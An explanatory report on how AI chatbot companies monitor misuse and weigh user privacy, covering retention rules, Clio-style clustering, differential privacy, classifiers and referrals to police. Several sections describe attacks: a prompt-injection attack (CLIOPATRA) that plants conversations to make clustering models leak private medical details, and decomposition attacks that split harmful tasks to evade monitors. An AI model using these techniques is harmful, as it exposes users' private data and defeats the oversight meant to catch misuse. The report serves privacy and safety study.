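# Monitoring AI misuse: user privacy and action against dangerous individuals

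## What can an AI company see of its users, and what can it do about one of them?

Companies that run AI chatbots watch for harmful use. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish rules against uses such as planning violence or breaking into computer systems, and run software over users' conversations to catch violations. Their monitoring takes two forms. *Aggregate monitoring* studies many people's usage together to describe patterns without identifying any user. *Case monitoring* examines a particular account's conversations to decide whether to act on that account.

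A company can identify a dangerous user only by giving up some of the privacy that aggregate reports protect. If an aggregate report showed that 60 people asked a chatbot last month how to poison a water supply, the company would know it had a problem. It could check whether the chatbot refused and retrain it if it didn't, but it wouldn't know who the 60 people were. Most of them would probably be students, novelists or people who work in water treatment. If one of them did plan to poison a reservoir, the company could find that person only by going back to the conversations and accounts, and it would have to look at the other 59 as well.

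### What the company holds, and for how long

A chatbot has to process the text of a conversation to answer it, so the company that runs it can read what people write, unlike the operator of an end-to-end encrypted messenger, where only the sender and recipient hold the keys. The company also receives a good deal of other information. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the user's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information, any files or recordings the user uploads, the device and browser, and the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection and reveals its rough location. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy listed much the same information, including a phone number.

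Even so, the company may not know who is typing. People can sign up with a false name and a new email address, and free plans don't require a payment card. Sometimes the company establishes a user's identity only after something has gone wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that a policy change effective July 8, 2026 lets Anthropic ask some users for a government ID and a selfie. An Anthropic spokesperson said this would apply to a small group whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, to give them a way to appeal and keep access.

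How long the material lasts depends mostly on the kind of account. Business customers often reach a model through an API, a connection over which their own software sends prompts and receives answers. Some of them have *zero data retention*, an arrangement under which the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. The periods in the table come from OpenAI's privacy policy and OpenAI's guide for developers, and from two Anthropic help pages, *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

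| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days after the user deletes it; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training |
| Consumer chat that breaks the rules | Longer, with no fixed limit | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years |
| Business use through the API | Up to 30 days by default | Up to 30 days by default; up to 2 years if flagged |
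| Zero data retention | No storage, except of suspected child abuse images | No storage, except for legal reasons or to combat misuse |

Deleting a conversation does not necessarily remove it if the company has already marked it as a violation. Even for customers with zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. Business use also differs in who can identify the user, which the table doesn't show. If a bank builds a customer-service bot on Claude, Anthropic's customer is the bank, and the bank may be the only one that knows who was chatting.

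Zero data retention became contentious in 2026. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, it required at least 30 days' storage for that model and later ones of similar ability because, as *Covered Models* explains, some misuse shows up only across many requests. Anthropic noted that nothing changed for people on consumer plans, whose chats it already stored. Many businesses in regulated industries objected to the requirement. In August OpenAI previewed an alternative, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's rule. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes OpenAI's system, in which software looks for patterns across conversations without letting the company's staff read them, and reports only the type and severity of a suspected problem. In September Anthropic published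 its own plan, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which would let customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage and have their own staff review what the software finds. Until that is ready, eligible customers can have zero data retention on the Fable models too.

### Identified, pseudonymous and anonymous data

Privacy law has fairly exact terms for how closely a record is tied to a person. A record is *identified* if it carries a name or something equally direct. It is *pseudonymous* if it carries a code instead, such as "USER12345", that whoever holds the key can link back to a person. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, gives an example in *Pseudonymisation when and how to apply it* (2025). A company runs an app that gives medical advice, and its quality-control staff check the advice using coded records.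 When they find a patient who got bad advice, they send the code and a message to another team, which looks up the patient and passes on the message. EU law still treats pseudonymous data as personal data because they can be linked back to a person.

*Anonymous* data cannot be traced back to a person by any means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), published in draft in July, add that whether data are anonymous can depend on who holds them. Hospital records without names may be anonymous for an independent research institute but personal for the hospital, which can still match them to patients. The guidelines also count people as identifiable if someone can tell them apart from others and treat them differently, even without knowing their names. By that test, an account is not anonymous to a company that can ban it, even if the user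 signed up under a false name.

Aggregate monitoring and case monitoring start from the same conversations but differ in what the software keeps. Aggregate monitoring tries to produce anonymous output. Anthropic uses its analysis tool Clio, which groups conversations by topic, for both. According to *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the research version never analyses an individual, but a small number of authorised staff can link the safety version's results back to accounts.

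### Flags and mistakes

Case monitoring usually begins with a *flag*, an automated signal that a conversation or account may involve misuse. Most flags come from a *classifier*, a program that sorts text into categories such as "harmless" and "possible threat", typically by scoring each text and flagging those above a cut-off. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) also mentions reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and reports from other users. Company staff may then read the flagged conversation, which is called *human review*.

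A *false positive* is a harmless user or conversation that the system flags as dangerous. Anthropic's post on *Clio* (2024) describes how the company's classifiers flagged job seekers who wanted help with their own résumés, because the résumés contained personal information, and Dungeons & Dragons players who were discussing combat statistics. The same classifiers also produced *false negatives*, sometimes missing harmful text when a user asked Claude to translate it. Both companies have had two years to improve since then, but any classifier makes both kinds of mistake.

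How strongly a flag suggests that a user is dangerous also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all users who are dangerous. Very few people who talk to a chatbot are planning a murder. Because harmless users far outnumber dangerous ones, even a classifier that seldom errs can flag more harmless people than dangerous ones.

### From a refusal to a call to the police

A company that suspects a user can respond in several ways, and the stronger responses generally require it to know more about the person. The mildest is for the model to refuse, which doesn't require anyone at the company to see the request or know who made it. The model can also keep talking but more cautiously, leaving out practical details and trying to calm the person down. Within one conversation, this requires no information about the user. Across several, the system has to know that the conversations belong to the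 same account, but not whose account it is. OpenAI added this to ChatGPT in 2026 by having a model write short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which the company keeps for a limited time. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI reported that safe responses improved by 52% in test cases about harming others and by 39% in cases about suicide and self-harm. It wrote these tests to be difficult and did not give the starting level, so it is hard to know how often ChatGPT still gets such cases wrong.

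Claude can end a conversation, which again doesn't require knowing who the user is. This is a weak defence against a dangerous person. Anthropic explained in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) that the user can open a new chat immediately or edit an earlier message. The company introduced the feature mainly out of concern for the model's possible welfare, and instructs Claude not to end a conversation when someone may be about to hurt themselves or others.

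A ban applies to an account, so the company doesn't need to know the user's name. Companies can warn a user or restrict some features first, but for threats of violence OpenAI aims to cut off access at once. OpenAI writes in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it also tries to ban the user's other accounts and stop new ones. To do this it needs some way to recognise the same person coming back, presumably by matching things like phone numbers, payment cards and devices. The user can appeal. A ban protects the product better than it protects the public, because the company loses sight of the person, who can go to a competitor or run a downloadable model at home. OpenAI had banned the account of the person who later carried out the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and had not told the police.

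A friend or relative may be better placed to help a user than the company is. Since May 2026, adult ChatGPT users have been able to name one whom OpenAI may alert. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the feature, which covers only self-harm. The contact has to accept the role in advance. If the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to send the alert, which OpenAI tries to do within an hour. The message gives the general reason but doesn't include any of the conversation. OpenAI needs only an address for the contact, who already knows who the user is. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can get similar alerts without signing up for each one. The same approach seems unlikely to work for someone planning an attack, who would have good reason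 not to name a contact.

The strongest response is a *referral*, a company's report of a user to the police or another authority without being asked. OpenAI says it notifies police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. This standard is its *referral threshold*, the level of evidence and danger at which it makes a referral. To act on a referral, officers need a name, an address or at least a lead, such as an IP address that an internet provider can match to a subscriber. In the more familiar case, the authorities approach the company. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 government requests for user data without content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests.

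### Different kinds of misuse

The same response won't suit every offence. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid many things, from academic cheating to terrorism, but the kinds of misuse that matter most for monitoring are violence, weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse material.

Child abuse material is the most settled case. An image can be illegal in itself, so the company does not have to predict what the user will do next, and US law requires it to report apparent cases. OpenAI finds known images by hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each file with a list of fingerprints from earlier cases. It made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, between January and June 2026. The law on these images is also why suspected ones are the exception to zero data retention.

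When a user may become violent, their words are often legal, and the danger lies in what they may do later, away from the computer. A refusal may make no difference to someone who already owns a gun, which is why family members and police become involved. Refusals do more against biological and chemical weapons, because a lack of knowledge may be what prevents the person from making such a weapon. Refusing also means the company doesn't have to judge the motives of everyone who asks.

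Cyberattacks and fraud tend to involve groups of accounts, often abroad and under false names, so calling the local police may achieve little. Ben Nimmo, who works on threat reports at OpenAI, and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including ones engaged in scams, hacking and covert political influence. Nimmo (2025) describes the usual response as banning the accounts and, where appropriate, sharing findings with partners. Even knowing the name on an account can mislead, because the account holder may be a victim. Anthropic has seen attackers use login credentials stolen from its business customers.

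Health officials faced a similar choice over HIV. They could track the epidemic using records without names, but they needed names to contact infected people and their partners, and collecting them risked frightening others away from testing. Therapists in much of the United States have a *duty to warn*, which legally requires them to take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient threatens, often by warning that person or the police. Their experience offers evidence on what happens when someone who hears confidences may have to report them.

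## How does aggregate monitoring work, how private is it, and what can it not show?

The best-documented system for aggregate monitoring is Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. It uses Claude to read a large sample of conversations, sorts them by topic and briefly describes each one. Staff can then learn that many people want help with eviction notices, for example, without reading anyone's notice.

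### From conversations to clusters

Clio begins by extracting *facets*, which are attributes of a conversation such as its length, its language or what the user wanted. Ordinary software can count the messages, but a model has to read the text to work out what the user wanted. In the original system, which Anthropic described in 2024, a small, cheap version of Claude summarized what the user wanted in at most two sentences. It was told to leave out names, locations, phone numbers and all proper nouns.

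Another program turns each of these summaries into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, so that summaries about similar things have similar lists. An algorithm called *k-means* then divides the summaries into k *clusters*. It places k points among the embeddings, assigns each summary to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its summaries, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Anthropic keeps k secret because knowing it would help people work out how much coordinated activity they could carry out before it formed its own cluster.

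Clio next applies a *minimum cluster size*, discarding clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. It counts accounts because one person can have hundreds of conversations about the same thing. For each remaining cluster, a larger Claude model reads 50 randomly chosen summaries from the cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a short name and a two-sentence description. Finally, Claude rates the descriptions for privacy from 1 (the text could identify a person) to 5 (it identifies nobody). Clio removes those that score below 3, the score for details that narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so a company can afford to do this often.

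To measure Clio's accuracy, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, on topics it had chosen in advance. Clio put 94% of them in the correct category out of 20 broad ones, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 84% on a second artificial set, which covered subjects such as making illegal drugs and glorifying violence. Anthropic thinks part of the drop came from Claude's reluctance to write realistic harmful conversations for the test. Sorting conversations by topic is a fairly lenient test for a monitoring system, because Clio could categorize every conversation about poisons correctly without distinguishing toxicology students from someone planning a poisoning.

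Anthropic also checked 5,000 real conversations for private information at successive stages. About 10% of the raw conversations contained some, as did 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. Claude did the checking here too. To test its reliability, Anthropic inserted invented private details into about half of a set of 1,237 cluster descriptions, and Claude classified 98% of the set correctly. The test covered only the kinds of private detail that Anthropic thought of inserting.

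### The safety version can lead back to accounts

All of this applies to the version of Clio that Anthropic uses for research. The safety version drops the minimum cluster size and the privacy audit, and a few authorised staff can link its results back to accounts. If a cluster looks suspicious, designated members of the Trust and Safety team can read the conversations in it and ban accounts. Anthropic does not ban anyone automatically because of a cluster. It also runs the safety version on some of its API traffic, but excludes trusted organisations with zero data retention.

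The safety version is therefore only partly aggregate. It uses clustering to decide which accounts to examine more closely, and that examination is case monitoring. Rules about which employees may see the data protect users at that point, but Anthropic could change those rules. In the research version, employees get only the descriptions, although Anthropic (2026) explains that it passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team when the descriptions show violations of its policies.

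Clustering is particularly good at finding coordinated abuse. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, so a classifier that checked them one at a time would have had nothing to flag. Anthropic investigated the accounts, concluded they were working together and removed them. It found another network because its accounts all used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and it caught several accounts reselling access to Claude.

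Anthropic also used Clio when it didn't know what kind of misuse to expect. After releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer in October 2024, it monitored a large sample of conversations with that version for problems its earlier tests had missed. Before that year's US elections, it looked for harmful clusters among conversations about politics and voting. Most of the election activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibited.

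Aggregate monitoring can also check the classifiers that flag individual conversations. Anthropic had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and where they disagreed, one of them was probably wrong. For instance, the classifiers were flagging harmless requests for help choosing a profile picture, but flagged only 31% of a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes. A company can fix problems like these without knowing who the users are.

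### Why clusters are a poor way to count misuse

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) strongly advises against using the size of a cluster to measure how common a harmful behaviour is. Claude is instructed to slightly favour cluster names that describe harm, which helps staff notice problems but also exaggerates them. For example, it can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow "nothing" as an answer, Claude will find something wrong in every one.

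The clusters are also somewhat arbitrary. Running the system twice on the same data gives different groups, because Claude words its summaries differently each time and k-means can divide them in many ways. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to count things and open-ended clusters to understand what is in each category.

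These mistakes are difficult to catch because the system prevents researchers from reading the conversations. Anthropic had this problem in 2026, when it let three outside groups study its usage data. The groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could check Claude's answers against the text. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, which are less casual. If a cluster suggests that 60 people asked how to poison a water supply, the company has good reason to investigate, but there may not have been 60 of them, and some may have asked something else.

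### A mathematical guarantee

Clio's privacy protection depends on Claude following its instructions, and nobody can prove that Claude always will. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google, 2025) presents an alternative based on *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change a published result. This method adds random noise so that someone who reads the result can't be sure whether a particular record was in the data.

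To state the limit exactly, let D be a collection of conversations and let D′ be the same collection with one conversation added or removed. Let M be the system that turns conversations into a published output, and let S be any set of possible outputs. The system is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of collections and every S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) is the *privacy budget*, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. If ε is 1, any output can be at most e (about 2.72) times as likely with the conversation as without it. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which this limit fails, typically about 1 in 100,000. If ε and δ are both 0, the conversation can't affect the output.

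Urania begins much as Clio does, with summaries and embeddings, but uses a version of k-means that adds noise to the cluster centres. It then adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops any cluster whose noisy size is too small. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. A model then writes a description of each cluster from its most frequent keywords, without seeing the conversations. Each noisy step uses some of the privacy budget, and these amounts add up to the total ε.

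The noise in the counts matters little for large clusters. Liu and colleagues used ε = 1 for cluster sizes, which by their formula gives an error of three or less about 97% of the time. A cluster of 60 conversations about poisoning water would almost always appear to have between 57 and 63, but a cluster with a single conversation would be hard to tell from an empty cluster.

Noise in the clustering step does more damage. Liu and colleagues measured what share of the topics from a simplified, non-private copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's output. The share was 91% with no noise, 72% at the weakest privacy setting and 8% at the strongest, where the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The descriptions also became vaguer. When a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the conversation ended up under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A list of 200 common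 keywords seems even less likely to include the name of an unusual poison.

Google has since used Urania on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini chatbot to make or edit images. It reports statistics such as the share of conversations in each cluster in which users asked to remove a person from a picture, and leaves out clusters of fewer than 50 conversations. The total privacy budget for these statistics was at most 0.04, far stricter than anything in the 2025 tests. With millions of conversations and yes-or-no questions, a little noise barely changes the results. Discovering rare topics privately is much harder, and those topics are often the important ones for monitoring misuse.

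### Is the protected unit a conversation or a user?

Urania's privacy guarantee covers one conversation. Liu and colleagues left protecting a user's whole history for future work. The difference is large for regular chatbot users, because a person with 100 conversations can influence where the clusters form and what several of them contain.

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) describes DP-SPIN, a system that protects each user's combined contribution to the statistics. It adds up everything a user contributes and scales the total down if it exceeds a fixed cap. Even someone with 500 conversations can't affect the result by more than the cap, so the noise only has to be large enough to hide a contribution of that size. Razeghi tested DP-SPIN on Amazon and Yelp reviews rather than chatbot conversations. The system counts only concepts the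 company has listed beforehand, so it would be less useful than Clio for discovering unexpected kinds of misuse.

### The same guarantee hides dangerous users

Suppose an investigator sees only the published output and uses it to decide whether to accuse a particular user of planning an attack. The investigator can use any rule to decide. Let S be the set of outputs for which the investigator would accuse this user under that rule. Let D be the data including the conversation in which the user plans the attack, and let D′ be the same data without that conversation.

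Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is then the chance of accusing the user if they had that conversation, which is the rule's true positive rate. Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is the chance of accusing them if they didn't, which is its false positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

The result also holds if the rule involves chance or an AI model. Under a property of differential privacy called *post-processing*, no further analysis of the output can weaken the guarantee unless it also uses the original data.

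If ε = 1, δ is small enough to ignore, and the investigator accepts a false positive rate of 0.1%, the rule can catch at most 2.72 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%, of dangerous users. Out of 1,000 people planning attacks, it would catch fewer than three on average, compared with one if the investigator accused people at random at the same rate.

The next table gives the same calculation for other budgets, again assuming 0.1% false positives and ignoring δ. The totals for Urania include the budget for choosing its keywords.

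| Total ε | Example | Most dangerous users a rule could catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Google's statistics on image conversations | 0.10% |
| 1 | The calculation above | 0.27% |
| 5 | Strictest setting in the 2025 tests of Urania | 15% |
| 17 | Loosest setting in the test of how many topics Urania kept | No limit below 100% |

These are upper limits, and a real rule would probably do much worse, since a few keywords about a cluster contain little information about any one member. Above an ε of about 6.9, the formula no longer rules out catching everyone. Many of the settings Liu and colleagues tested are above that, so the mathematical guarantee at those settings is weak, even if the noise makes anyone hard to identify in practice.

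The ceiling also depends on what the investigator is comparing. In the calculation above, the harmless user didn't have the incriminating conversation. If they had a harmless one in its place, the two collections differ by one removal and one addition, so the definition applies twice. The factor becomes e^(2ε), which raises the ceiling from 0.27% to 0.74% at ε = 1. If a user plans an attack over five conversations and the guarantee covers only one, the factor is e^(5ε) and the ceiling is 15%. A guarantee for the whole user would keep it at 0.27% for any number of conversations.

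The formula limits only how much the report can add to what the investigator knows from elsewhere. If the police already suspect someone because of a threat made at work, they can still suspect that person after reading the report. The company may also still have the original conversations, and differential privacy in its published reports doesn't prevent it from running classifiers on them.

Differential privacy can't expose a would-be attacker while keeping everyone else hidden, because it applies the same limit to every conversation, whatever its content. Raising ε enough to reveal a poisoner would weaken the protection of someone asking about an HIV test by the same amount.

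### A minimum cluster size hides a lone actor too

Clio has no such formula, but its research version hides a lone attacker in a simpler way. Suppose exactly one person in the sample asks how to poison a reservoir. K-means assigns that conversation to a cluster. If the cluster is very small, Clio discards it. Otherwise, the conversation is part of a larger cluster, perhaps about water treatment. If that cluster has 1,000 conversations, the model that describes it receives a random 50, so there is only a 5% chance that this one is included. Even then, the model is instructed to write a name that fits most of the cluster.

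Anthropic acknowledges that Clio is "not useful" for finding a single example of extreme misuse. Clio can also miss a small group. With a minimum of 50 users per cluster, 49 people with the same dangerous interest might not appear at all, or might appear only within a broader cluster, because Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small to release.

Readers can occasionally detect a single conversation in the aggregate numbers. In Anthropic's example, a report on a cluster of 100 conversations puts 70% at "low" frustration and 29% at "medium". The system suppresses the "high" category because it is too small, but a reader can infer from the missing 1% that it contains one conversation. The reader still can't tell whose it was. An analyst who learned this way that one person had asked about attacking a school would need a different system to find them.

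A minimum cluster size is also a weaker protection than differential privacy. A cluster of 50 accounts hides each member only if the other 49 belong to unrelated people. If one person controls those 49 accounts, the cluster still meets the minimum even though it contains just one real user.

### Testing the informal protections

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested a simple clustering system by planting "canaries", such as invented email addresses and phone numbers, in 3,000 artificial conversations. When the system described clusters by quoting example conversations, canaries appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Mehta then required at least 25 conversations per cluster and removed text that looked like an email address, a phone number or another canary. After these changes, no canaries appeared in the descriptions, but the number of published clusters fell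 from 54 to 32.

Both results are close to what one would expect from the design, since quoting conversations is an obvious way to leak their contents and the filter was designed to recognize the canaries' format. It would not have caught a description such as "the only female firefighter in a small town". Mehta also based the minimum on the number of conversations rather than users, and didn't test Clio, where Claude is instructed not to quote identifying details. The results mainly suggest that companies building something simpler than Clio shouldn't put users' own words in the reports.

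*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) presents a more serious challenge to Clio. It describes an attack by someone who already knows a little about a target and wants to learn more. The attacker plants conversations that are likely to end up in the same cluster as the target's. The planted conversations also contain text intended to make Clio's models include private details in the cluster's description, a technique called *prompt injection*. The attacker then looks for those details in the published clusters.

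Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Anthropic's system, built from the published prompts, rather than the live system. They filled it with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and added artificial medical conversations as targets. For each of the 100 targets, the attacker knew the person's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to find out which disease appeared in their medical history. With Alibaba's Qwen models running the system, the attacker extracted a disease for 65% of the targets and was right in 98% of those cases. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had written the prompts, the attacker extracted a disease for only 17%, but was right every time. An attacker who saw no clusters and guessed from the known facts would have been right for 22% of the targets, without knowing which guesses to trust.

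The attack became much less effective as the number of conversations grew. When the test used Claude models and the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack worked on 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Real studies include even more conversations. But a company can't defend a privacy promise by saying it fails for only 2% of people, particularly if the attacker can tell which answers are right.

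The weakest part of the system was the privacy audit. Annamalai and colleagues ran it on 163 cluster descriptions from which they had correctly extracted a disease. It flagged none of them and gave the best possible score to more than half. The auditing model's explanations were that the descriptions contained no names or places, and that age, gender and symptoms were general information. This helps explain how the same kind of audit scored 98% in Anthropic's own test. A model can be good at detecting names and still fail to flag a description of a 47-year-old man with particular symptoms, even though someone who knows him may recognise him from it.

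Human reviewers might do better, but one version of the attack makes the descriptions look innocent. With Claude models, only about 15% of these descriptions contained the target's age, gender or symptoms, but the attack still worked on a quarter of the targets when the attacker knew five symptoms.

Annamalai and colleagues then tried the attack on a version of Urania. With Claude models, the share of the attacker's answers that were right fell from 100% on Clio to 65% at ε = 50 and 48% at ε = 25. Those budgets are so loose that they formally guarantee practically no privacy, but the noise still helped because it sometimes put the wrong disease in a description and the attacker couldn't tell. This is encouraging for differential privacy, although the test assumed that each user had only one conversation, and a system with a much smaller ε would lose more of the topics that a safety team wants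 to see.

### Anthropic's audit and the reply to it

Annamalai and colleagues told Anthropic about the attack before publishing it. Anthropic accepted that such attacks posed a risk but questioned how feasible they were. It was considering better filters for sensitive information in both the summaries and the cluster descriptions, and tighter limits on who could use Clio.

In August 2026, however, Anthropic announced that it had given more people access to the results. Researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The researchers never saw the conversations, and Anthropic's staff reviewed every cluster description before sharing it. Anthropic then published the clusters.

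Anthropic also commissioned an audit from a privacy group at Imperial College London. According to Anthropic, the group had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users, or learn something private about them, from the clusters. It couldn't identify anyone, but it did link one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description repeated some distinctive wording from the software. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation, since it didn't point to any person or organisation, but plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially. That should make the published data more private, but it will also hide larger groups of dangerous users from anyone who relies on that data.

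The audit assumed an outsider who works only from published material. Anthropic also considered an attacker who plants conversations, but judged this "extremely difficult in practice". It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so the attacker wouldn't know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to land in a random sample, form a large enough cluster and pass the reviews. Anthropic separately considered a malicious researcher, and argued that its review of the study design would catch them.

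Annamalai and colleagues replied that the audit doesn't rule out their attack. A researcher, or someone who knows one, could learn about a study in advance and plant conversations while it was collecting data. Anthropic had considered insiders and planted conversations separately, but not together. They added that Anthropic's privacy claims now depend largely on how hard it is to insert huge numbers of conversations, possibly millions, and that Anthropic's own misuse reports describe people doing this routinely. They think an audit should assume a stronger attacker than the one who currently seems most likely.

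Random sampling probably protects users more than this reply suggests. If a study includes one conversation in 400, an attacker who needs 49 planted conversations in the sample would have to create about 20,000. The target's conversation would have only a 1 in 400 chance of being included, and the attacker can't improve those odds. Stealing a chosen person's medical history this way doesn't seem worth the effort. It might be more worthwhile for an attacker who would accept any victim from a long list, although Annamalai and colleagues haven't tested attacks on many people at once.

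Still, the Imperial group searched for private information in clusters that, as far as anyone knows, nobody had tampered with. It found none, which is good evidence that an ordinary reader can't identify users from the published data, but little evidence about whether an attacker could do so by tampering with the data first. To test that, Anthropic would have to let auditors plant conversations before a study begins and then try to recover details about volunteers.

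## How is one dangerous user found among millions, and how often is the flag wrong?

Case monitoring has to end with a decision about one account, which companies reach in steps. Software checks every conversation, a larger model rereads the few that look suspicious, and employees read some of what is left. No company could afford to have people, or even a large model, read everything. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google, traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a fast test ruled out most of the candidates and slower tests checked the rest.

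### From a cheap check to an investigation

OpenAI starts by running automated tools over prompts, answers and uploaded files, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. Anthropic's check for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons starts with something cheaper, a *probe*. As a model processes each word, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*, which represent what it has read so far. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers as its input, so it doesn't have to process the text again. In its simplest form it computes

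p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at the current word, w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result, p, is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), if the probe's score is high enough, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this task then reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. Anthropic ran the system in the background on real Claude traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared more than 99 of every 100 exchanges it received.

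A flag in that system blocks an answer, and no employee has to see it. When text is flagged for violence at OpenAI, reviewers read it along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for investigation. In an investigation, the company assesses the overall risk against set criteria. OpenAI keeps its criteria for contacting the police flexible, because someone planning an attack may never tell ChatGPT the target, the weapon or the date. Its investigators also watch for banned users who return with new accounts.

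How many mistakes a company can accept depends on what a flag leads to. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company released Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, knowing this would frustrate many legitimate users. The system sent blocked questions to Opus 5, a less capable model, so someone who asked about a blood test got a weaker answer. Retraining in August cut the number of blocked questions by about 85%. The initial error rate would have been much harder to defend if every flag had led an employee to read the person's chats.

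### A message, a conversation or a whole account

A single message often isn't enough to tell what someone is doing. In a *decomposition attack*, the user splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested how well monitors catch such attacks. They used about 6,200 artificial transcripts of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, and allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of the harmless transcripts. A monitor built on Google's Gemma 4 caught 78% of the decomposition attacks when given only the agent's latest message, and 94% when also given everything before it.

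Some people spread a plan over several conversations. At a briefing reported by Axios, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of a user who asks in one chat about a weakness in a company's software and in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security engineer might ask both questions, but together they give more reason to look. Anthropic introduced its 30-day storage rule because plans can be spread across chats in this way.

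Reading more context can save a harmless user from a false accusation, but it also exposes more of her life to a reviewer. A message asking how long a sedative takes to work reveals little about its author. The rest of the conversation might show that she is caring for her dying mother, which would explain the question. Her account's history might also include her own diagnosis, her divorce and her employer's plans, and a reviewer who opens it to clear her of suspicion can see all of that.

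OpenAI's safety summaries are short notes about earlier warning signs, meant to carry over only the relevant part. In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Some notes evidently contain mistakes, which are hard to correct if the model that later uses the notes can't see the original words.

### What current detectors achieve

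A monitor can detect most attacks and still flag them at the wrong time. In each harmful transcript, Pramod and colleagues marked the interval between the agent's first harmful step and its completion of the user's overall goal. Most of the monitors built on Gemma caught between 78% and 96% of the decomposition attacks, but their first flag fell inside the interval in only 14% to 50% of them. Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early, often while the agent was doing preparatory work that caused no harm by itself. If the company uses flags to block harmful actions, an early one interrupts someone who hasn't done anything wrong yet. Early flags are more useful for finding a person who is planning an attack, but they are also harder to distinguish from false ones.

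The same difference in purpose affects how flags on refusals are judged. Pramod and colleagues made copies of the harmful transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step, and most of the models they tried as monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. They count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. But a person who asks for help poisoning a reservoir is just as dangerous if the chatbot refuses. A company looking for dangerous people would want to keep some of these flags, and would need a different test to identify them.

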